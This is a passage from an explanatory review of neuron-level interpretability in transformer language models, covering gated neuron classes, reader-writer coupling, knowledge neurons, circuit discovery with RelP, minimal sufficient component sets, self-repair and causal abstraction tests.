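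The classes also depend on a cut-off of 0.5, which Gerstner and Schütze call permissive. A write vector with a cosine of 0.5 to u has a component at right angles to u that is 87 percent of its length. Many orthogonal output neurons also belong to clusters centred above or below zero, so they strengthen or weaken their input somewhat.

In most neurons, g and u are nearly at right angles, but they can still both check for the same concept. For example, if g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), each has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction (1, 1). A strong positive activation requires both readings to be positive, so the neuron responds to a narrower range of inputs than it would with two identical read vectors. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. They found something close to it in a neuron for "well", which fires most strongly on "Oh" in a text that continues "Oh, well".

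### When the gate is negative

The class of a gated neuron describes its behaviour only when the gate reading g · x is positive. The silu function is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28, so a negative gate reading reverses the neuron's effect and makes it weaker:

| g · x | u · x | Activation | Effect if u and c point the same way | Effect if they point opposite ways |
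|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.45 | Strengthens | Weakens |
| 1.5 | −2 | −2.45 | Strengthens | Weakens |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Weakens | Strengthens |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Weakens | Strengthens |

"Strengthens" here means that the write moves u · x further from zero, in whichever direction it already points.

One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron: its write vector points towards "again", while its read vectors g and u both point away from it. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) expected g · x and u · x to have the same sign most of the time, because g and u are similar. They recorded the neuron's behaviour on 20 million tokens in *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's text examples by the four sign combinations. In 67.7 percent of cases, g · x was positive and u · x was negative, so the neuron subtracted "again". In the strongest examples, the next word is usually an adverb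 such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", so the neuron may be ruling out "again" where a similar word fits.

In 17.3 percent of cases, both readings are negative and the neuron adds "again". In the strongest of these examples, "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The neuron therefore promotes "again" where a reader would most expect it, although its weights put it in a class of neurons that remove what they detect. A list of its largest positive and negative activations would not show this behaviour, because larger activations come from other sign combinations. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern for two of the four combinations.

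These examples show that the negative range can have a readable use, but not how much the model depends on it. Other models provide some evidence on this. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examines neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs. The distinctive part of their distribution lies in the negative range in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, but in the positive range in OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also treat activations with two negative readings as a separate case when they study which activations a model needs for reasoning.

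The sign of a neuron's activation can also obscure what the neuron promotes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it promotes the tokens that its write vector ranks lowest. Choi and colleagues' automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Someone who knew only the activating texts might call the neuron polysemantic, but it promotes the same name in both cases.

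### Reader and writer as a trained pair

Weights alone don't show how often a neuron is in a state where it responds. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, therefore compare the write vector with an effective read vector. For each input, they find the direction in which a small change to the stream would raise the neuron's activation fastest, taking into account the slope of the activation function and the rescaling before the block. The effective read vector r is the average over many inputs. Its dot product with the write vector is the pairing coordinate:

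m = r · c = |r| |c| cos θ

where θ is the angle between r and c. If m is negative, the neuron is opposed, meaning that its write pushes against the direction that made it fire. If m is positive, it is amplifying. For the removing neuron at the start of this section, the slope is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. If it fires on half of all inputs, r is (0.5, 0) and m is −0.4, ignoring the rescaling.

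Oh and colleagues trained ungated models with 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters on educational web text, using at least three random starts for each size. They first tested whether training determines which write vector goes with which read vector. They used a matrix J, which describes how a small change in the stream alters what the block adds, and compared it with its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped. Their score is 1 if the two are the same and −1 if they are exact opposites.

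This score depends on how the read and write vectors are paired. Suppose two neurons have effective read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and write vectors (−1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. The first neuron is opposed, the second is amplifying, and the score is 1. Swapping the write vectors between the neurons keeps the same four vectors but lowers the score to −1.

Oh and colleagues shuffled the write vectors within every block 999 times and recalculated the score each time. In each trained model, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffled versions, which would happen at most 1 time in 1,000 if the pairing were random. Untrained models scored within the shuffled range. A gated model of about 124 million parameters also passed the test, though it beat the shuffled pairings by only about a third as much as its ungated counterpart did. In the middle of the 405M models, about two thirds of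 the excess over the shuffled score came from pairs of different neurons that read each other's writes, rather than from each neuron's relation to itself.

The sign of m gives more direct evidence about single neurons. In the 405M models, 83.2 percent of neurons were opposed after training, up from half before training. Among the sixteen neurons with the largest pairing coordinates in each block, 98.5 percent were opposed, and the few amplifying ones were in the last two blocks. The sign of a weakly paired neuron can depend on which inputs are sampled, but the strongest neurons kept their signs on a larger sample.

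In most blocks of five separately trained GPT-2 small models, the strongest neurons became mostly opposed after a few hundred training steps, when their pairing coordinates were only about 1 percent of their final size. This opposition forms in training on web text, stories, news and books, but not when the tokens are in random order. Short-range patterns in text are enough to produce it, since the strongest neurons reach more than half of their normal opposition when token order is intact only within chunks of four tokens, and all of it with chunks of 32.

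Oh and colleagues tested whether write vectors adjust to read vectors or the reverse by shuffling the write vectors of the 29M model partway through training and then continuing to train it. The write vectors turned towards the ones paired with their new read vectors in an undisturbed copy of the model, while the read vectors hardly moved. When they shuffled the read vectors instead, the write vectors again adjusted to match. This makes sense because a write vector receives updates only from texts on which its neuron responds. What a neuron promotes therefore seems to depend on what it detects more than the reverse.

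After the three earlier shuffles, the model's loss returned to within 0.004 nats of the undisturbed copy's, but the write vectors recovered only partly, ending with cosines of 0.2 to 0.6 to their counterparts in that copy. A different pairing can therefore support the same performance. Oh and colleagues also compared shuffles that changed the weights and outputs equally but damaged the symmetry to different degrees. The more damaging shuffles raised the loss by only 0.004 to 0.009 nats more than the less damaging ones. The researchers don't know why training favours opposition.

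### Most writes go to later neurons

Oh and colleagues then classified all 294,912 neurons in the three 405M models. For each neuron, they recorded which texts make it fire, how its write affects its own reading and later neurons, and how far it directly moves the next token's logits. A neuron counts as acting on the logits if, when it fires most strongly, it moves them by at least a quarter of the gap between the two leading tokens.

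| Group | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Acts through later neurons, with little direct effect on the logits | 71% |
| Acts on the logits | 8% |
| Moves the logits by less than the cut-off | 10% |
| Handles numbers, dates, citations or non-Latin scripts | 8% |
| Ambiguous or unreadable | 3% |

Five in six of the neurons that act on the logits are in the last quarter of the model. For most other neurons, a list of promoted tokens describes only a small part of what they do. Even the strongest direct effects occur only rarely. Of the neurons with the largest effects on the logits at peak activation, 31 percent still have a sizeable effect at the 99th percentile of their activations, and 1 percent do at the median.

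The main result is fairly secure, but the sizes of the smaller groups depend on the cut-off. The share of neurons above it, including some that handle subjects such as numbers, is 10.6 percent. It would be 16.8 percent with a cut-off of 0.20 and 7.0 percent with 0.30. Language models assigned the labels from the recorded measurements, and a second model agreed on the group in about 92 percent of cases and on the narrower class in 76 percent. The largest class, which Oh and colleagues call "opaque-trigger", contains 29 percent of all neurons, so it remains hard to name what many neurons detect.

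An opposed neuron doesn't necessarily suppress the words it detects, because its read and write vectors are rarely exact opposites. Oh and colleagues compared the sixteen tokens that each effective read vector favours with the sixteen that the write vector suppresses. For three neurons in four, the two sets had no token in common. One neuron fires on words such as "algae", "bacteria" and "hemoglobin" but promotes "them", "the" and "a". A clearer case is a neuron in a small model trained on books, which detects women's names and titles and suppresses "her" and "she".

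An opposed neuron can still raise the correct next token's logit. In one of the 405M models, 167 of 381 strongly paired, opposed neurons did so on average.

### Where the gated and ungated results clash

These results seem to contradict those of Gerstner and Schütze, who found mostly conditional enrichment in the early-middle layers of gated models. Oh and colleagues found mostly opposition across most layers. Much of the disagreement comes from the gate. In the first block of OLMo-1B, a gated model, one neuron in 200 is opposed when measured by its weights u and c, but 199 in 200 are opposed when measured by the effective read vector, which Oh and colleagues used.

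An invented example shows how both can be correct. Suppose the dot product of u and c is 0.6, and silu(g · x) is −0.1 at 95 percent of positions and 1.5 at the other 5 percent. Its average is −0.02, so this part of the pairing coordinate is 0.6 × (−0.02) = −0.012. The neuron is opposed on average but strengthens its input at the few positions where it fires strongly. (The full coordinate also includes the gate's own response and the rescaling.)

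Oh and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the positions where the gate was negative. The weights and the effective read vectors then agreed on the sign for 90 to 92 percent of neurons in every gated model tested. *GLUScope* reports that in OLMo-7B, neurons with a higher cosine between u and c tend to have a positive gate less often, so the neurons that look most like enrichment neurons are the most likely to be in the reversed state. The classes based on weights are probably the better guide for naming a neuron by its strongest activity, while the pairing coordinate is better for naming it by its average effect.

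In the ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained at 124 million and 405 million parameters, weights and effective read vectors give the same sign for 96 to 99 percent of neurons. Agreement is lower in GPT-2 small, probably because many of its neurons often receive inputs in the range where GELU's output falls as its input rises.

A neuron's depth isn't enough to predict its role without knowing the architecture and the measure used. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the 2024 study of GPT-2 found depletion neurons mostly in earlier layers, whereas in gated models they appear mostly in later ones. But Oh and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, the share of neurons whose read and write vectors have a negative dot product rises with depth. These counts need not conflict, because depletion requires the two vectors to be strongly opposed, while a negative dot product may be tiny.

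### Describing both sides

If what a neuron detects differs from what it promotes, an automated description should benefit from evidence about both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests this on 100 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs, half of them from feed-forward layers. It compares descriptions based on the texts that activated each latent most with descriptions based on the tokens its output direction favoured. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the latents. Combining them gave a broader description for 23 percent and a more accurate one for another 23 percent.

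This comparison included only descriptions that had passed tests on both the input and output sides. The two sides might differ more often in an unselected sample. The percentages also may not apply to a model's own neurons, because the comparison used SAE latents.

Avrahamy and colleagues point out that different inputs activate different parts of a neuron's read vector, but the neuron writes its whole write vector each time it fires. A neuron with several meanings in its read vector can therefore serve separate purposes on separate occasions, while any unrelated meanings in its write vector are always promoted together. For example, if a neuron responds to "until" in some texts and to "negative" in others, and its write vector favours both dates and numbers, either input will promote both. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about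 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron that fires on several unrelated kinds of text may therefore still have an output that can be clearly named.

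## What happens when neurons are removed, kept or changed

A name can fit the texts that activate a neuron even though the model's answers hardly depend on that neuron. In tests on GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that well-described neurons causally carried the concepts in their descriptions. Researchers have to change a neuron in the running model to find out whether it affects the output.

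A set of neurons is necessary for a prediction if removing the set changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when researchers keep the set and remove everything else. In steering, researchers raise or lower the neurons' activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the neurons' names.

These tests can give different results for the same neurons. Suppose a model predicts "than" whenever that token's logit is above 1, and two neurons each add 2 to it. Either neuron alone is sufficient and neither is necessary, although removing both changes the prediction. If the logit has to exceed 3 instead, each neuron is necessary and neither is sufficient. Doubling one neuron's activation raises the logit by 2 in both cases, so steering would not distinguish between the two cases.

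### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express single facts. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each feed-forward neuron by

Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost by setting this one neuron to zero. The team approximated the integral in 20 steps and kept high-scoring neurons that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact.

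This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, over 27,738 facts. The small number is partly a result of the method, because the team adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

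Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to the neurons with the highest activations changed the probability by less than 2 percent, so a neuron can fire strongly on a prompt without much effect on the answer. A further experiment tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's token vector from the write vectors of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's token vector. This made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never did.

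These are real effects for so few neurons, but a 29 percent fall only lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, and the same answer may well remain the most likely one. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this one of their main objections in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. They applied the same method to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a word such as "this" or "these" agrees with its noun. The method picked out one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the neurons it found in four such datasets changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues on larger models, where edits of this kind succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time.

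Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find it. This suggested that the neuron could be named for plurality. But suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") and merely occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word co-occurrence, not knowledge.

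They found similar limits in ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues that changes a feed-forward weight matrix instead of a few neurons. ROME succeeded on at least 96 percent of direct edits in GPT-2 XL. Yet after an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache but did not change its answer for "tooth pain".

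The low flip rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because other neurons may supply the same information when a few are removed. The model might also store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is Canada's capital" separately. The results for "scattered" and "tooth pain" are harder to explain in these ways, and suggest that names such as "plural" or "dentists treat toothache" are too general for what the neurons or weights do.

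### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A handful of knowledge neurons was supposed to explain how a model recalls a fact. Arora and colleagues allowed larger sets of neurons and looked for the smallest set that still accounted for nearly all of a behaviour. They call such a set a circuit, meaning a part of the model's computation responsible for a particular task.

Their main tests use Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. The simplest give the model "The parents" and compare its predictions for "are" and "is". Harder ones put other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or add a relative clause. Each sentence has a partner in which the relevant noun switches between singular and plural. For each task, the team chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

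The measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. If C is the circuit, C̄ is every other neuron, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the neurons at their averages, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behavior remains when every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average over the dataset. Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit's neurons are fixed instead. Suppose the whole model scores "are" 4 logits above the alternative, and the difference is 0 with every neuron at its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the other neurons give 0.2 without it, its completeness is 0.05. The ideal faithfulness is 1, which would mean the circuit is sufficient, and the ideal completeness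 is 0, which would mean the model needs the circuit as a whole.

The circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of the block's output coordinates. The only step between the two is the down-projection, which multiplies each activation by its write vector and sums the results. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations per layer before this step and 4,096 coordinates after it, so the smaller circuits come from the larger set of units. One neuron's contribution is a single number before the down-projection. Afterwards it is spread over thousands of coordinates, each of which also contains contributions from other neurons, so preserving it may require keeping many coordinates.

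The attribution scores fit this account. Scores for neuron activations varied more than scores for output coordinates and had more extreme values, so a short list of neurons covered more of the total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread more evenly through the model than the highest-scoring output coordinates, which were concentrated in the last two layers. Arora and colleagues found the same hundredfold difference in Gemma 2 2B.

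### How RelP chooses the neurons

The most direct way to score a neuron is activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value from the partner sentence and reruns the model. Patching every neuron in Llama this way would take hundreds of thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each neuron's change in activation by a gradient, the rate at which m changes for very small changes in that activation.

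A gradient can mislead about the effect of patching because it estimates the effect of a small change, and patching often makes a large one. For example, the silu function is flat at an input of −1.28, where its output is −0.28. The gradient through silu is zero there, so whatever produced that input gets no credit, even though the output is not zero.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the multiplication but calculate the rate differently. RelP treats several quantities as constants at their values for the current input: the divisor in the rescaling step, the attention weights, and the fraction by which silu multiplies its own input. At −1.28 that fraction is 0.22, so credit passes through. A neuron's score is

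(a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂m/∂a

where x and x′ are the paired sentences and the derivative comes from the simplified calculation.

For gated neurons, RelP also halves the credit given to each reading, because the two shares would otherwise add up to twice the activation. In the earlier example, g · x = 1.5, u · x = 2 and the activation is 2.45. Once silu's fraction is fixed at 0.82, the activation is 0.82 × 1.5 × 2. Without the halving, multiplying each reading by its derivative would assign 2.45 to the reading along g and another 2.45 to the reading along u.

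Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from RelP and ordinary attribution patching with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward blocks, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. They tested whole blocks, but Arora and colleagues extended RelP to single neurons and the connections between them. RelP's advantage is smaller elsewhere. On Mueller and colleagues' *MIB* benchmark, its average error for Llama 3.1 equalled that of a version of attribution patching.

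Arora and colleagues used RelP to reach near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks with about 200 neurons. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over ten steps between the paired activations, needed more neurons. The researchers used RelP only to select neurons and computed the scores on the unmodified model, so errors in RelP's approximations cannot inflate the scores. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when they selected neurons without using the partner sentences, which matters because most real text has no partner.

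Two hundred neurons is a tiny share of the model's 458,752, but the mechanism also includes the attention heads. They keep working in this test and have to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence also counts as two units. The connections are much harder to reduce. Starting from 1,000 neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to bring faithfulness above 80 percent.

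### From Dallas to Austin

The agreement tasks show that a small set of neurons can control the choice between two verb forms. To test whether neurons also correspond to steps in a longer inference, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five leading tokens. They excluded by hand 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

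| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a separately chosen factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's name. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the State group did not change the top answer. This may have been because other neurons perform the same function, or because the State neurons respond to the word "state" in the question without helping to answer it.

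One neuron in layer 23 had a strong effect on its own. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in references to state capitals. When the team scaled its activation from zero to twice the normal value, the top answer could switch from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This causal evidence agrees with the description and also suggests that the neuron helps turn a state into its capital.

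The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, using learned units similar to transcoders. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew those categories when they selected 23 neurons from 257, and the match provides little information about the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

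### How many components carry one prediction

A circuit for a task has to work on many sentences, but Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* counts the components behind a single prediction. It uses the model of GPT-2 small's size, which has a combined 46,080 neurons and attention channels. The count starts from direct logit attribution and depends heavily on how one treats negative contributions.

The number of components needed to reach 90 percent of the total contribution to a token's logit depends on how we calculate that total. Suppose three components add 5, 4 and 1 to the logit, another 1,000 add 0.1 each, and 1,000 more subtract 0.1 each. The net total is 10, and the two largest components supply 90 percent of it. If we add up the absolute sizes instead, the total is 210, and reaching 90 percent takes 1,793 components.

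In Oskin's model, the median prediction needs 53 components to reach 90 percent of the net total, 11,974 to reach 90 percent of the positive contributions, and 23,971 to reach 90 percent of all contributions when their signs are ignored. The contributions that oppose the predicted token are 20 times the net total in this model, and the median across all eighteen models in the study is seven times.

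The signed count assumes that the cancellation remains intact. In the invented example, the count leaves out the 1,000 small positive components, but removing all of them would lower the logit by 100. Tests on the running model provide some support for signed accounting. Removing the 64 components with the largest signed contributions lowered the target logit by 5.5 times the average change in other tokens' logits, compared with 3.2 times for the 64 largest by absolute value.

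To measure necessity, Oskin removed components from the top of the signed ranking until the prediction changed. This procedure changed 73 percent of predictions, and the median number of components removed in those cases was 13. Removing the same number of random components changed at most 5 percent of predictions. The removed components are necessary as a set, but the model may not need every one of them.

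The test of sufficiency keeps a few components at the predicting position and sets every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. The remaining components then recalculate their activations from whatever is left in the stream. Choosing the components takes a search:

1. Start with the set whose removal changes the prediction.
2. If the model no longer produces the same token, find the kept component that has lost most of its contribution and restore the components that supply its input. Repeat until the token returns.
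3. Remove every member that the set can do without.

The search kept a median of eight components. Eight random components reproduced the token on none of 115 predictions, and the eight with the largest direct contributions did so on 7 percent. The search is needed because strong contributors may fail without the weaker components that feed them. Oskin excluded the 12 percent of predictions that the current token's vector could produce on its own.

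The eight produce a particular word mainly in their original context. When Oskin kept the same sets in a different context, the original token appeared only 7 percent of the time, so the sets do not simply force out that word in an otherwise empty model. A small set also works when the removed components are not set to zero. In a separate comparison, the search needed 16 components when the rest were set to zero and 18 when a fixed linear map of each layer's input replaced them.

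In twelve models trained by others, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the sufficient sets ranged from 2 to 16 components. The largest models had sets at the lower end of this range. These sizes are upper bounds, because the search may miss a smaller set.

Several features of the method make the numbers look smaller or cleaner than those of a full explanation. The signed ranking counts only what a component writes directly to the output, and it gives later layers too much credit. Oskin traced the inputs of the 53 components back through the neurons that supply them and arrived at 736, or 1.6 percent of the model. All the predictions studied gave the top token a probability of at least 0.3, and less confident predictions involve more components. Counting whole attention heads instead of channels lowers the 53 to 24.

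A set of components can also carry 90 percent of the credit for a prediction without preserving 90 percent of its strength. In another sample, Oskin kept only the components that together carried 90 percent of the credit, typically 57 of them. The predicted token's lead over its closest rival still fell by 10.8 logits, so the rest of the model clearly contributes to the prediction. Keeping random sets of the same size instead reduced the lead by 36.2 logits.

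### Why one count gives hundreds and another gives eight

The 200 neurons for verb agreement and the eight components for one token come from tests with different demands:

| | Arora and colleagues | Oskin |
|---|---|---|
| The set must work for | Every sentence in a task | One prediction |
| Units counted | Neurons at every position | Neurons and attention channels at one position |
| Replacement for other units | Their average | Zero |
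| What continues as normal | Attention | All other positions in the text |
| What must survive | The size of a logit difference | The top token |
| Typical size | About 200 | 8 |

A single set for a whole task must include every component required for any of its sentences. If each of 40 predictions used four shared components and four that no other prediction used, the combined set would have 4 + 160 = 164 members. Preserving the size of a logit difference is also harder than keeping a token in first place, because the token can stay first after losing most of its lead. A sufficient set of eight can also depend on earlier positions, where thousands of neurons may already have processed the subject of the sentence.

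Model size doesn't explain the gap, since Oskin also found small sets in a model with 7 billion parameters. The smaller count is more relevant to explaining what produced a particular word, but a set that works for one word is not enough to predict or control how a model handles agreement in new sentences.

### Backups and self-repair

For many predictions, more than one set of components is sufficient to produce the result. When Oskin repeated the search from a random starting set, it usually succeeded again, but the two sets it found shared only 31 percent of their combined members on average. About a fifth of the pairs had no members in common. Removing a neuron from one set may therefore have little effect, because another set remains.

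Other components can also change their behaviour after a removal, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer and partly made up for the loss. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have given the model an obvious reason to learn backups.

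Late feed-forward blocks contributed to the repair because they normally lower the logit of the token that attention favours, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Removing the attention layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 2. A third of the direct loss is offset without any backup taking over. The opposed neurons of the previous section could have this effect, since they write against the direction that makes them fire.

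In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed. Part of the repair came from small groups of neurons that normally erase the head's output, and the neurons involved differed between prompts.

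Another part, possibly 30 percent, came from the final rescaling. Removing a component usually makes the final stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every logit grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, a component with no other indirect effects changes the logit by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

If the original logit is 12, the direct loss is 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2 percent change in scale hides almost half of the loss. Oskin avoids part of this problem by measuring the difference between the predicted token's logit and that of its closest competitor, which cancels any shift common to all logits.

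The self-repair experiments removed attention heads or layers, so their percentages do not necessarily apply to single neurons. But Oskin's removals included neurons, and the target logit still fell by only about half as much as direct attribution predicted. Repair can even restore a changed prediction when more components are removed. This happened to 11 to 28 percent of predictions in the six models that Oskin trained for the study.

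A small effect from removing one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron does nothing. It shows only that the rest of the model can work about as well without it. Removing groups of neurons is more informative if random groups of the same size are removed as a control. The replacement value also affects the results, although in Oskin's tests of necessity, zeros, averages and values from other texts gave results within seven percentage points of one another.

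### A small set can still be hard to name

A person can examine eight or even 257 components one at a time, but could hardly do so with 23,971. A small enough causal set therefore makes it feasible to read a prediction, but the names given to its components may not describe what they do.

A neuron's automatic description can miss its role in addition. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found neurons that contribute when the answer ends in a particular digit. One neuron's attribution score is higher for a random sum ending in 1 than for a random sum ending in another digit 99.9 percent of the time, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. A neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about years and US presidents. The researchers found hardly any comparable neurons for remainders after division by numbers other than 10, so the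 pattern is unlikely to be an accident of searching through many neurons.

These neurons have readable roles, but those roles were not apparent from the texts that activate them most. The agreement circuits contain similar cases. For one of the highest-scoring neurons, the automatic descriptions link positive activations to the Portuguese word "podem" and negative activations to direct references to objects or concepts. The researchers looked at the examples themselves and found that the negative activations mark plural subjects in English.

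Examining a component closely sometimes yields no useful name. In one of Oskin's examples, the model predicts "have" after "When everything is going well then you just", and 18 components are enough to produce this prediction. Only one of them, an attention channel in the second layer, changes the prediction when removed alone from the intact model. The channel responds most to "national" and "cor" and favours "cy", "sh" and "interpreter". It affects the answer by feeding a neuron that fires on words such as "to" and "could" and promotes verbs such as "make" and "ask". That neuron feeds another, which favours "have" over every other token in the vocabulary. The two neurons are fairly easy to read, but nothing in the channel's word lists explains why the prediction depends on it.

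## When several neurons amount to a readable operation

In Oskin's "have" example, one readable neuron feeds another, and the second favours the word that the model predicts. To call such a group an operation, we also need a rule for how the parts combine and evidence that the model follows it. We need the same kind of evidence, on a smaller scale, to say that a single neuron computes "A and not B".

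### Six tests

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a complete record of a network's weights and activations explains very little to a person. They ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. An important tool for answering this is the interchange intervention, the kind of swap that the *MIB* benchmark used to test for the carry in addition. Researchers copy an internal value from one run (the source) into another (the base) and make the matching replacement in the algorithm. If the description is faithful, the network and the algorithm should give the same output.

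Suppose a neuron computes "A and B", the base input contains only A, and the source input contains only B. The neuron doesn't fire on either. But if we insert the source's reading of B into the base run, both operands are present and the neuron should fire. A description such as "responds to A" would not predict this.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures faithfulness as the share of such replacements in which the algorithm and the network agree. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if it scores 100 percent and an approximate one if it scores lower. Huang and colleagues set the strictest standard, defining a causal explanation as one for which the replacement works on every pair of inputs.

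An accuracy score also needs a baseline. If the four combinations of A and B are equally common, the rules "fires on A" and "never fires" both correctly predict whether an "A and B" neuron fires 75 percent of the time.

Sharkey and colleagues criticise interpretability researchers for often treating hypotheses as conclusions. They recommend testing a description by using it to predict the effects of interventions, explain unusual failures, or build a replacement part. Cammarata and colleagues took the last approach in an image network, replacing parts of a curve detector with handmade versions.

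For neurons, these ideas lead to six tests of a composed operation:

1. On new text, the named operands predict when the neuron fires.
2. The stated rule predicts firing better than any rule that uses only one of the operands.
3. When researchers make each operand present or absent, in all four combinations, the neuron's output changes as the rule requires.
4. The neuron's write has the named effect, such as raising the score of a particular word.
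5. If the account includes a later unit, that unit uses the write as claimed.
6. The account covers a stated share of the model's behaviour.

The operands need precise definitions, or nobody can decide whether a text contains them. Huang and colleagues note that even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether 2000 counts. The comparison with one-operand rules matters because features often occur together. If 95 percent of the passages with A also contain B, the rules "A" and "A and B" make different predictions for only 5 percent of them.

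### AND and AND-NOT in a ReLU neuron

The ReLU neurons for "A and B" and "A and not B" described earlier work for inputs of 0 or 1, and so do these two versions with higher thresholds:

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | ReLU(a − b − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If f(a, b) is a neuron's output, we can measure how far the effect of one operand depends on the other by calculating

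f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This is 0.5 for the left-hand neuron and −0.5 for the right-hand one. For a neuron that simply adds its inputs, it is zero.

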